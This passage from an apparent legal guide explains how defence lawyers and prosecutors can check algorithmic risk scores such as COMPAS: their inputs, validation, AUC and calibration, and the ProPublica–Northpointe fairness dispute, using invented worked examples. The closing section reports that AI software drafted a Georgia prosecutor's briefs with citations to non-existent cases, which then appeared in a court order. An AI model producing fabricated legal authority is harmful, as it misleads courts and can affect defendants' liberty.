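Seeing the answers may not be enough if the points assigned to each one are secret, as Glenn Rodríguez discovered. His case concerned parole in New York, not sentencing. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, described it in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Rodríguez had spent twenty-six years in prison for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but in July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. New York's version of COMPAS used the official disciplinary record, but the evaluator had also answered yes to question 19, on whether the person appeared "to have notable disciplinary issues".

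Rodríguez could not look up how much his answer to question 19 affected his score, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on everything except that question. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed only the answer to question 19, from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1. This is good evidence that the question was heavily weighted, although it came from someone else's assessment and Rodríguez still could not calculate his own score.

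In September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that his answer should change. Nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and this time the board released him. It is therefore impossible to know how much the score mattered at the first hearing.

Wexler also wrote about the case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), saying that without the weights Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. That slightly understates what he achieved, since the coordinator had accepted that the answer was wrong, but he never got an official recalculation. Rudin and colleagues concluded from his case that access to the inputs does not help a wronged defendant unless the scoring method is open too.

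A trade secret is commercial information that a business protects by keeping it confidential. Written Description (2017), a blog on intellectual property, predicted that secrecy would become more important for risk assessment because a court ruling had made such software harder to patent. Under evidence law, a defendant normally has to show that the material he wants is likely to be relevant. If a privilege protects the material, he often has to show that it could be necessary to his case, which is difficult when he has never seen it.

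Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because it is historically unfounded, harmful to defendants and unnecessary to protect the secrets' owners. According to Pamela Samuelson's 2017 review for Jotwell, courts at first recognised no such privilege, even in civil cases, and no state had one for criminal evidence until California passed a statute in 1991. The legislature wanted to keep secrets from the public during a trial, not from the defendant.

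In 2015 a California appeal court applied trade secret privilege against a defendant, Martell Chubbs, whose lawyer wanted the source code of a program that had analysed DNA evidence. The trial judge had ordered the developer to disclose the code, but the appeal court reversed the order. According to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have also refused requests for forensic source code.

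Wexler's alternative is a protective order, which lets the defence team examine the material but penalises them for using it for anything else. Judges in civil cases often make such orders, even between business rivals. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay in the *Houston Law Review*, makes a similar comparison with patent cases, where courts have generally limited the privilege even though the person asking for the secret may be a competitor. A defendant awaiting sentence, by contrast, has little commercial use for a table of risk weights.

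The main argument for the privilege is that companies will not invest in these tools if courts can make them reveal how the tools work. Washington Monthly reported some evidence against this. The developer of STRmix, a DNA program with a claimed 54 percent of the US market, gave defendants access to its source code under protective orders and said that the business depended on training and support. Disclosure can also reveal problems. After a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to hand over the code of its own DNA program, experts found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

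Wexler concedes that protective orders do not remove every risk, because people cheat and a defence expert may work for a competitor. A short table of weights is also easier to remember and reuse than a large body of code. However, the owner can sue anyone who misuses the secret, whereas a defendant who cannot check a score may have no other way to show that it is wrong. Wexler's position is stronger for sentencing, although most of the cases she relies on concern forensic evidence at trial.

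Judges also have a reason to want disclosure. *Injustice Ex Machina* recounts that Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in *Loomis* that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". A judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for his age cannot tell how far a new drug treatment programme, say, should offset those points. Rudin and colleagues report that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

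MacKenzie recommends that other states copy a 2019 Idaho law that stops vendors from using trade secrecy to protect risk assessment tools. The law may apply only to pretrial release tools, so lawyers should read its wording before citing it at sentencing. In a state without such a law, the defence can offer to accept a protective order. If the judge still refuses to order disclosure, the defence can ask that the score be given no weight, and should put the refusal on the record in case of an appeal.

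### Checking each answer

The reviewer should look for a document that supports each answer on the completed form. For a prior conviction, this is the final judgment from the court that heard the case. A police record or charge sheet is not enough, because it may not show how the case ended. For failed supervision, the document is the order that revoked probation or parole. A payslip or a letter from an employer can confirm the employment answer. If the reviewer finds no document, the officer should explain where the answer came from.

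Dismissed charges are a common source of mistakes. A criminal history printout may list a charge without its outcome, and an officer counting the entries can easily mistake a dismissed charge for a conviction. Arrests cause a similar problem. If one arrest leads to four charges and one conviction, the right count could be one or four, depending on the instrument's definition. The reviewer should also check that nobody has counted the current offence as a prior one. The COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charges, according to Rudin and colleagues.

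An entry may belong to someone else, particularly if the defendant has a common name. Comparing the date of birth on each court record with the defendant's will catch many of these mix-ups. Fingerprint records are better evidence when two people share both a name and a date of birth.

Blank answers need attention because a person or the software has to decide how to score them. If the officer did not ask about work and the program treats the blank as "unemployed", the defendant gets points for a question nobody asked him. The manual should state the rule for missing answers, and the reviewer should compare it with how the blanks on this form were scored.

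Subjective items are the hardest to check. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, reviewed risk assessment questionnaires and score sheets and found that several widely used instruments count a defendant's abstract beliefs, friends and family relationships towards the score. She considers these items empirically unsound and argues that they raise constitutional questions. A court file cannot show whether someone has a bad attitude, but the reviewer can ask what the defendant said or did, whether the officer wrote it down at the time, and whether the manual's definition covers it. If nothing in the notes supports the answer, the defence has good reason to ask for a new score without those points.

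Mistakes can also lower a score, so prosecutors have as much reason as the defence to check the answers. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone recorded a defendant's criminal history as far shorter than it was. The court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander.

Nobody has good figures on how often such errors occur. Rudin and colleagues looked for signs of them in COMPAS records from Broward County, where the scores informed pretrial decisions. They listed people with long records who had low scores for violence. One man with 28 prior charges, including 11 for robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest score. According to Northpointe's guide, only age and age at first arrest reduce the score, so a job or a good education should not have offset this history. The researchers suspected that someone had entered the wrong inputs or left some out.

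Without the formula, Rudin and colleagues could not prove that the apparent mistakes were real, and Northpointe's later statement about counting arrests rather than charges weakens their inference. Eleven robbery charges, for example, could come from a single arrest. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using arrests, the link between criminal history and the general COMPAS score looked somewhat clearer. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore have been differences in counting.

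The researchers also suggested, hypothetically, that a 1 percent error rate across the 137 answers COMPAS collects could put several wrong entries on almost every person's form. That overstates the effect. If errors were independent, about three-quarters of forms would have at least one, and about two-fifths would have two or more. The violence score uses at most 26 of the answers, so fewer than a quarter of those scores would contain an error, and some errors would not change the result. Even that rate would justify checking every form.

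### A worked example

The defendant, instrument and numbers in this example are invented. A court has convicted a 22-year-old man of burgling an empty shop. He is unemployed, and police first arrested him at 19. The probation officer has recorded three prior convictions and a failed period of supervision. The instrument has five items and a maximum of 13 points. Scores from 0 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 8 medium and 9 to 13 high.

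| Item and points | Recorded answer | Original score | After the first correction | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25: 3 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prior convictions: one or two, 2; three or more, 4 | Three | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed supervision: 3 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Unemployed: 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First arrest under 18: 2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **9** | **6** |
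| **Risk band** | | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |

The defence lawyer obtains the court file for each prior conviction and finds that the court dismissed one of the three cases. The man has two priors, so he should get 2 points for that item instead of 4. His total falls from 11 to 9, but he remains in the high band. If the presentence report gave only the band, the correction would make no visible difference.

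The lawyer then asks for the order that ended the earlier supervision. It has the same name but a different date of birth, because it concerns another man. Removing those 3 points lowers the score to 6, which is medium.

The points help the lawyer decide where to focus. Correcting the supervision item alone would have reduced the score from 11 to 8 and moved the man into the medium band, while correcting the conviction count alone would have left him in the high band. Once the count is corrected to two, disputing just one of the remaining convictions would not lower the score, because one prior carries the same points as two. Without the points, the lawyer would know that two answers were wrong but not which one had put her client in the high band.

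Both corrections still belong in the file. The Kansas Legislature's rules, for example, require officers to attach a defendant's earlier criminal history worksheets to a new presentence report, and generally allow a court in a later felony case to take notice of them. A dismissed case that stays on the worksheet could add points again years later. The lawyer should ask the officer for a new score sheet showing a score of 6 and a rating of medium, and ask the judge to replace the old sheet with it before the hearing starts.

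## Testing whether the tool is valid for this defendant

After both corrections, the man in the example has a score of 6 and a medium rating. His lawyer now knows that the answers are right, but not how often people with that score reoffend. Validation studies estimate this by comparing a tool's predictions with what people went on to do. A tool that did well in such a study may still predict poorly for a defendant who lives in another state or is much younger than the people studied.

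### Questions for the supplier

The supplier may be a company, a sentencing commission or the probation office that uses the tool. The reviewer should ask:

- What outcome does the score predict (any new arrest, a conviction, a violent offence)?
- How long did the researchers follow people?
- Whom did they study, where, and in what years?
- When did the supplier last renorm the tool, meaning update its comparison group and cut-offs?
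- For each risk band, what reoffending rate did the tool predict, and what rate did researchers observe?
- What are the calibration and error rates for each race, gender and age group?
- Did anyone independent of the supplier do the testing?

The outcome and the follow-up period determine what a risk percentage means. Pennsylvania's three-year rate counts only arrests that lead to a conviction, while another tool might count any arrest within two years, so a 30 percent risk would mean different things on the two tools.

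Location matters because offending, policing and supervision vary from place to place. Wisconsin had no completed local study of COMPAS at the time of *Loomis*, but Minnesota has since completed one of another tool, the LS/CMI. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* used 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022 and the views of probation staff in 43 agencies. The LS/CMI is a Canadian tool and one of the most widely used in corrections, but in Minnesota it predicted reoffending only weakly to moderately. Because the study concerned corrections, not sentencing, a Minnesota lawyer can cite it as evidence about the tool's predictions but not about its effect on sentences.

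Renorming matters most for a tool like COMPAS, which ranks each person against a comparison group. If each score from 1 to 10 covers a tenth of that group, an 8 means the defendant scored higher than about 70 percent of it. If the group dates from fifteen years ago, the 8 may no longer describe his position among current defendants. Even an up-to-date 8 is only a rank, so the reviewer still has to ask how often people with that score reoffend.

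A tool can also perform well on average but poorly for a small group. An Indigenous prisoner raised this issue when he challenged Canada's prison service in *Ewert v. Canada*. A lawyer for a 22-year-old, for example, should ask for the tool's results for people under 25.

### AUC and calibration

Most validation studies report a figure called AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A tool that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

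Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take their sentencing figures from a 2022 review of nine instruments by Fazel and colleagues. The AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82 overall, but from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The most extreme results therefore came from smaller studies, where chance has more influence. A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six instruments used in pretrial release.

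These results are all better than guessing, though 0.57 is only slightly better. At 0.75, the tool still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. A statement that an instrument "has been validated" could refer to either figure, so the reviewer should ask for the number.

The share of correct predictions, usually called accuracy, is a separate measure from AUC, so an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of predictions are correct. Accuracy can also mislead badly when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, but it is useless.

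AUC has a more serious limitation for a judge, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a publisher claims that 30, 50 and 70 percent of people in the low, medium and high bands reoffend, when the true rates are 15, 30 and 55 percent. Correcting these percentages would leave the AUC unchanged, since the order would stay the same. But a judge who believed the publisher would think a medium-risk defendant had a 50 percent chance of reoffending, when the real chance was 30 percent.

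A calibration check would catch this error. Researchers take everyone to whom the tool gave a predicted rate of, say, 30 percent, and check whether about 30 percent of them reoffended. A judge sentences one person at a time and doesn't need to rank defendants, so calibration is usually more relevant than a test of how well the tool ranks people. Yet Fazel and colleagues found that very few studies reported it. The reviewer will often have an AUC but no evidence that the percentages are right. In that case, the reviewer can use the score to claim that people in this band reoffend more often than those in the band below, but not to say how often.

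Calibration can also worsen while the AUC stays the same. If reoffending falls by a third in every band, the ranking still works but all the predicted rates are too high. Pennsylvania's commission developed its points from people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, so a lawyer there should ask whether anyone has compared the predicted rates with recent reoffending rates.

### What re-arrest data miss

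Validation studies usually count people as reoffenders if they are arrested or convicted again. Many crimes never come to police attention, so some people counted as not reoffending did reoffend. The police also arrest some people who did nothing wrong.

These errors matter more because they affect people unequally, depending partly on where the police work. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 former defendants, 40 of whom commit a new offence. The police arrest 20 of the 40 in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 10 in the other, so the recorded re-arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. A perfectly calibrated tool would then rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend no more often. A validation study would not reveal the problem, because it would test the tool against the same arrests.

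Counting convictions removes many mistaken arrests but still misses every crime the police did not detect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failing to appear in court or breaking parole conditions. This is sensible advice for research but doesn't help a sentencing judge much, because missed court dates are mainly a pretrial concern and the number of recorded parole violations depends on how closely an officer supervises the parolee. A separate rate for serious violence may be more useful, since police often learn of those crimes from victims and hospitals rather than from patrols.

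Records also cannot show what people in prison would have done in the community. When Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated the effects of Virginia's diversion instrument, they assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption may be wrong if judges imprisoned people for reasons the score did not cover, such as a gang tattoo. A reviewer should ask how a validation study treated people who spent the follow-up period in custody.

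### What a medium rating means in the example

Suppose that the supplier of the invented instrument answers every question and provides re-arrest rates over two years. These rates are illustrations too.

| Risk band | Re-arrests per 100 people | People with no re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 85 |
| Medium | 30 | 70 |
| High | 55 | 45 |

The corrections moved the man from a group in which slightly more than half of people are re-arrested to one in which 30 out of 100 are re-arrested within two years.

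Of the 30 people in the medium band whom the police re-arrest, 6 are accused of violence. The other 24 might have been arrested for anything from another burglary to driving without a licence. A judge could easily take "medium" to mean a one-in-two chance of a serious crime. A presentence report could avoid this misunderstanding by stating, "Of 100 people with this rating, police re-arrested 30 within two years, 6 of them for a violent offence."

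The label also covers every score from 5 to 8, and people who score 5 are probably at lower risk than people who score 8. Since the man's score of 6 is near the lower end, 30 percent may overstate the risk for people with his score. His lawyer should ask for the rate at each score.

She should also ask how many people each rate is based on. If the supplier followed only 100 people with a medium rating, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 40 percent through chance alone. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about three percentage points either way.

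No sample size would show whether this man is one of the 30 who will reoffend or one of the 70 who will not. Someone also had to decide to label a 30 percent rate "medium". Lowering the cut-off for "high" would apply that label to more people who will reoffend, but also to more who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of cut-off as a value judgment, not an empirical one, so a judge is free to disagree with it.

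### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about whether a risk tool treats groups fairly began with an investigation by the non-profit news outlet ProPublica. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people whom police had arrested in 2013 or 2014. They then looked at who faced new charges within two years, which was also Northpointe's benchmark. These were pretrial scores, so the results do not directly concern sentencing.

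Of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61 percent did. Of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 percent did. Pennsylvania's commission found that forecasts of rare crimes produce many false alarms, so the low figure for violent crime does not necessarily mean that the tool ranked people badly.

The finding that drew the most attention was that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants, though at roughly the same overall rate. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk rating as white defendants who did not. White defendants more often received a low-risk rating and then reoffended. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, Angwin and colleagues found that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending, and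 77 percent more likely to get one for violence.

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis in a reply by three of its researchers, *COMPAS Risk Scales*, whose subtitle claimed that the scales showed "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that people with the same rating reoffend equally often whatever group they belong to. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes a related objection from critics of ProPublica's method. They said that comparing false positive rates across groups can mislead unless it accounts for each group's base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends.

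An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and the tool rates everyone high or low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 500 | 200 |
| High rating, reoffended | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Low rating | 500 | 800 |
| Low rating, reoffended | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| People who did not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
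| Of those, had a high rating | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A test like Northpointe's shows no problem here, because each rating means the same thing to a judge whichever group the defendant belongs to. A high rating means a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and a low rating means a 20 percent chance.

A test like ProPublica's shows a large disparity between the groups. Among people who did not reoffend, 33 percent of Group A had a high rating, compared with 11 percent of Group B. Among those who did reoffend, 57 percent of Group B (160 of 280) had a low rating, compared with 25 percent of Group A (100 of 400).

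The disparity follows from the arithmetic. Because a high rating is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, every three correct high ratings come with two wrong ones. Group A has 300 correct high ratings, so it must have 200 wrong ones, while Group B has 120 correct and 80 wrong. Group A also has fewer people who did not reoffend, so its wrong ratings fall on a smaller number. In general:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

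Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people with a high rating who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders who got a high rating. The false positive rate is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 33 percent, for Group A and 0.39 × 0.67 × 0.43, or 11 percent, for Group B. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates can match only if s also differs, which means the tool misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova published a proof of this conflict in 2017. The conflict does not arise if the groups have equal base rates or if the tool never makes a mistake.

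A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but the labels would then mean different things for the two groups. To bring Group A's rate down to 11 percent, the tool would have to move about 333 people from the high band to the low one. If they were typical of the high band, 200 of them would reoffend. The reoffending rate in the low band would be 36 percent for Group A and 20 percent for Group B, so a judge would be wrong to find "low" equally reassuring for both.

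Comparing AUCs would not settle the matter either. In the table, the AUC is 0.71 for Group A and 0.66 for Group B, even though each label is equally reliable in both groups. A lawyer who hears that a tool is "less accurate" for one group should therefore ask which measure the speaker means.

Researchers have mostly used measures closer to Northpointe's. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of pretrial tools and found that predictions were generally about as good for each racial and ethnic group, although three studies found worse results for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that the review relied on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

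In an individual case, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the risk band means the same thing for the defendant's group as for other groups, because the judge will act on it. A legislature or court system deciding whether to use the tool at all has more reason to look at false positives, because it is choosing who will be harmed by the tool's mistakes. Angwin and colleagues had good evidence that false positives were more common among black defendants in Broward County. But neither consistent bands nor equal false positive rates can show whether the groups' base rates reflect differences in offending or in policing.

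### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers argue that forcing a tool to treat groups more equally makes its predictions worse. In criminal justice, worse predictions could mean that courts release more people who go on to harm someone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this loss of accuracy is overstated, because those who calculate it measure accuracy against re-arrests.

Residents of the two neighbourhoods offended equally often, but the police re-arrested twice as many in one as in the other. Adjusting the tool to give both neighbourhoods the same average score would make it look less accurate when measured against arrests, even though its scores would be closer to actual offending.

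Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalysed ProPublica's data with causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from the effects of traits correlated with it. They concluded that the data contained racial bias and that commonly used prediction models made it worse. They also found that fairness constraints, which limit how differently a model may treat groups, need not make the model less accurate at predicting what the court cares about, such as violence.

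The disagreement depends largely on how much of the racial gap in re-arrest comes from policing. If most of it does, correcting the scores will cause few or no additional mistakes. If much of it reflects real differences in offending, perhaps because of poverty or age, the correction will cause some mistakes that the original tool would have avoided. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable figures exist only for arrests. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats different base rates of offending as fact, but the same lack of data makes it hard for them to prove that adjusted scores track actual offending more closely than the original scores.

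Their claim that models add to the bias should also be treated with caution. They describe the Broward records as COMPAS's training data, the past cases used to set a model's weights. However, ProPublica had collected scores that COMPAS had already given to people under arrest. The data Northpointe used to build the tool may have been different. The article gives good reason to doubt any stated "cost of fairness" based on arrests alone, but it does not show that the cost is zero in every court.

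### Checking a tool before a court adopts it

Individual defendants can rarely pay for a validation study, so much of this work has to happen before a tool reaches the courtroom. In March 2026 a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, published a guide for agencies that are considering such tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) divides the decision into five phases:

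1. Define the problem and check that the agency has the staff and data to manage a tool.
2. Classify the tool's risks and likely benefits.
3. Negotiate the contract.
4. Run a pilot and put safeguards in place.
5. Monitor the tool and reassess it.

The classification phase begins with a list of uses that should not go ahead unless the agency can remove the problem. These include systems that decide on detention or sentences without the possibility of substantial human review, and systems that impair a person's right to contest a decision. Any other tool that influences sentencing counts as a "substantial" risk.

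If pilots or independent research support a tool's claimed benefit, the agency may proceed with extra safeguards and written approval from its head. If the evidence is weak, the advice is generally to avoid the tool. Agencies should compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same resources, not with doing nothing. For a risk instrument, the alternative might be a short formula based on age and criminal record, or more time for probation officers to write full reports.

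The extra safeguards include a validation study by experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency, who should use representative data and publish their results. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), the edition with appendices, turns this into contract terms. The vendor should disclose known limitations, provide evidence of bias testing across groups and repeat the validation after updates. The agency should be able to refuse an update that changes the risks, and independent experts should have the right to audit the tool.

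With these terms, a reviewer could answer most of the questions on the list, but the agency would still have some hard choices to make. It must specify "fairness metrics appropriate for your context", and according to the glossary, such measures may conflict. If an agency writes only "the tool must be fair to all groups" into its contract, it has not chosen between Northpointe's test and ProPublica's.

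The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a pilot of at least six months for tools with substantial risk. Six months is long enough to find software faults and confused users, but too short to check predictions of reoffending within two years. An agency would also need to test the tool on past cases, or treat its predictions as provisional until enough time has passed to check them.

Many courts already use a tool. The guide recommends that they review their existing tools, starting with those that influence detention, sentencing or release. The agency should ask whether it would approve the tool if someone proposed it today. If the tool would fall into the "generally avoid" category, the agency should look for alternatives and plan a transition. Tools with substantial risk need a full reassessment every year, and sooner if the agency starts using them on a new population.

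The guide is voluntary, and many agencies lack the expertise to follow it. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warned that under-resourced courts, prosecutors' offices and probation units cannot evaluate these tools rigorously, while vendors market to them directly. The task force did not settle how smaller agencies should get independent advice, but it suggested shared review bodies as one possibility.

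The Council on Criminal Justice published the promised case studies, *Critical Case Studies*, in September 2026. They cover software that drafts police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify prisoners, but not sentencing. All three cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't show whether agencies that follow it make better decisions.

The guide can still help in an individual case. It tells agencies to record their assessment in a classification memo and to treat the memo as a public record, with some protection for confidential material. A defence lawyer or prosecutor can ask the probation office for the memo. The lack of a memo is not by itself a legal ground for excluding the score. But if the office also cannot say whom the tool was tested on or what its bands mean in practice, the lawyer has a strong argument that the judge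 should give the score little or no weight.

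## What a prosecutor should check before relying on a recommendation

A prosecutor may have to deal with an algorithmic recommendation when making a plea offer, addressing the judge at sentencing, answering a defence objection or reviewing an old sentence. When a high score supports the sentence the prosecutor already wants, they may be tempted to quote it without checking it.

### The State's argument in Loomis

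At Eric Loomis's sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that the COMPAS report showed "high needs" and a high risk of violence, reoffending and pretrial misconduct. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recorded that the prosecutor called all of these "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The presentence report had said that such scores were for identifying offenders who should receive treatment or other help, and problems that the conditions of supervision should address. The Supreme Court had not yet set its own limits on using the scores, but the prosecutor could have read the presentence report's warning against using them to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe a sentence should be.

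The three scores also deserved different treatment. The pretrial score was irrelevant because Loomis had already pleaded guilty. The violence score had weak support. California's corrections department had reported in 2010 that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. A New York study had also found the reoffending scale satisfactory. A prosecutor who knew this research could have cited the general score, stated its limits, and left out the other two. High needs are mainly a reason to plan treatment, and the defence could just as easily have cited them to argue for a community programme.

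In the plea agreement, the State had promised to leave the sentence to the judge's discretion but argue "aggravating and mitigating factors". Under guidance from the National Center for State Courts, which the Wisconsin court quoted, a risk score should not count as an aggravating or mitigating factor when a judge decides how severe a sentence should be. On that view, the State should have used the scores only to argue about supervision.

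A proper submission might have read as follows (the wording is invented, but the facts come from the case):

> "The aggravating factors are the flight from police and Mr Loomis's record on supervision, including at least five returns to custody while on parole. That record is reason enough to doubt that probation would be safe. The general reoffending score also supports that doubt, but it describes a group, draws partly on the same record and has not been validated in Wisconsin. The State does not offer the score as a reason for prison or a longer term. If the court orders supervision after release, the needs assessment may help it choose the conditions."

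This version is less forceful than what the prosecutor said but would be easier to defend on appeal. It gives the judge a reason for refusing probation that doesn't depend on COMPAS, as Wisconsin now requires. It also directs the judge to a proper use of the assessment, since Loomis's sentence included five years of supervision after prison.

### What a prosecutor must disclose and correct

Rule 3.8(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt for their own lawyers, requires prosecutors to give the defence timely notice of any known information that tends to negate guilt or mitigates the offence. At sentencing, they must also give the defence and the court all known mitigating information that is not privileged. *Prosecutor's Duty to Disclose Evidence and Information Favorable to the Defense* (2009), an opinion by the association's ethics committee,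 reads the sentencing duty as covering anything that might lead to a more lenient sentence.

That definition covers many problems with a score. A prosecutor who knows that a court dismissed one of the recorded convictions must say so, even if the defence has not noticed. The same applies to a certificate showing that the defendant has completed drug treatment since the assessment. A study showing that the tool predicts poorly for people of the defendant's age probably counts too, because a judge who knew about it might give a high score less weight.

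The constitutional duty to disclose is narrower than the ethics rule. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* and later cases, prosecutors must disclose favourable information only if it is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. That is difficult to prove about a risk score, especially if the judge says, as Loomis's judge did, that the sentence would have been the same without it. The ethics rule applies whether or not the information would have changed the result. In 2009 the committee knew of only two jurisdictions, Colorado and the District of Columbia, that had tied their version of the rule to the constitutional test.

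However, the ethics rule, Rule 3.8, covers only what the prosecutor knows. The American Bar Association does not read it as requiring a search for favourable information, so an office that never asks whether its tool works has nothing to disclose under the rule. But MacKenzie and Wallace argue that failing to disclose a tool's limitations, especially its error rates or known biases, may violate both *Brady* and Rule 3.8, and that lawyers who rely on risk scores without understanding their weaknesses risk misleading the court. The second argument is more useful here, because a prosecutor who tells a judge that a defendant is "high risk" is making a factual claim and should have a basis for it. The prosecutor may have no duty to investigate a score that nobody mentions.

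Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants* cites the American Bar Association's 1993 standards for prosecutors, which ask them to seek a fair and informed judgment on the sentence and not to measure their success by how severe it is. A prosecutor who follows these standards would report a mistake that raised a score as readily as one that lowered it.

Enforcement of Rule 3.8(d) is weak. The ethics committee observed that disciplinary authorities rarely bring cases that raise questions about how to interpret it. Compliance therefore depends largely on supervisors, who must take reasonable steps to make sure the lawyers in their office follow the rule.

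### Before the plea offer

A score can affect a case before any judge sees it, because a prosecutor who expects a high rating may offer a harsher plea deal. In the invented burglary case, an offer based on the original score sheet would have assumed a high rating instead of a medium one. If the defendant had accepted that offer with a fixed sentence, nobody would have had much reason to look up the old court files.

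A prosecutor may agree to follow a recommendation before it is written. *Plea Bargains* (2026), a Utah Attorney General's Office policy for its own lawyers, allows them to agree to defer to whatever the presentence investigation recommends. Deferring to a probation officer who has studied the case is often sensible, but if the officer relied on a risk instrument, the prosecutor has also accepted any mistakes in the score. A safer agreement would let both sides correct the facts in the report and comment on any score it contains.

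The Utah policy also tells prosecutors to consider the victim's position, their supervisors' views and the alternatives to prison that would be fair for the offence. A risk score covers none of this, so a prosecutor cannot work out an offer from the score alone.

The timing of disclosure matters more when the plea largely fixes the sentence, because the defendant may agree to a term based on a mistake in the score before the sentencing hearing. A prosecutor could argue that disclosing the mistake can wait until that hearing, since Rule 3.8(d) deals with mitigating information about the sentence separately from information about guilt or the offence. But the ethics committee wants disclosure early enough to help the defence decide whether to plead guilty, and a prosecutor should apply the same reasoning to any score that influenced the offer.

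### Sentencing proposals in China

Chinese prosecutors have more influence over the sentence. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, as amended in 2018, a suspect who admits the offence and accepts the proposed punishment can receive leniency. The suspect normally signs a statement accepting the proposal, with a defence lawyer or duty lawyer present. The prosecutor then submits the proposed sentence to the court, and some prosecutors use software to calculate it.

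By law, the court should generally adopt the charge and the proposed sentence. Exceptions include cases where the conduct was not a crime, the defendant did not admit guilt voluntarily, or the defendant now denies the facts. If the court considers the proposed sentence clearly inappropriate, or the defence objects to it, the prosecutor may revise it. If the prosecutor refuses, or the revised proposal is still clearly inappropriate, the court decides the sentence.

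These safeguards are better at catching large mistakes than small ones. In an invented example, a program wrongly counts an old theft case that ended without a conviction, and proposes 20 months in prison instead of 16. The defendant accepts because he doesn't know how the program reached its answer. The judge may have no reason to call 20 months for a theft clearly inappropriate, and the defendant's signature makes the proposal look more reliable than it is. The defendant then serves four extra months because of a mistake that a clerk could have found in the court file.

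A prosecutor in this system therefore needs to check the calculation before showing the suspect the proposal. The suspect's lawyer should see the facts entered into the program and the past cases or rules behind the suggested term, because an objection is most useful before the suspect signs. An American prosecutor offering an agreed sentence has a similar responsibility, although the court's freedom to reject the agreement depends on local law.

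### Unchecked AI text in prosecutors' filings

Courts have started to punish prosecutors who file AI-generated text without checking it. The cases below concern false legal citations rather than risk scores or suggested sentences, but an unchecked recommendation could end up in a court's judgment in the same way.

In Georgia, Hannah Payne was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other offences, and she asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft the State's briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge, and did not verify the citations. The judge denied the request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. The order cited cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

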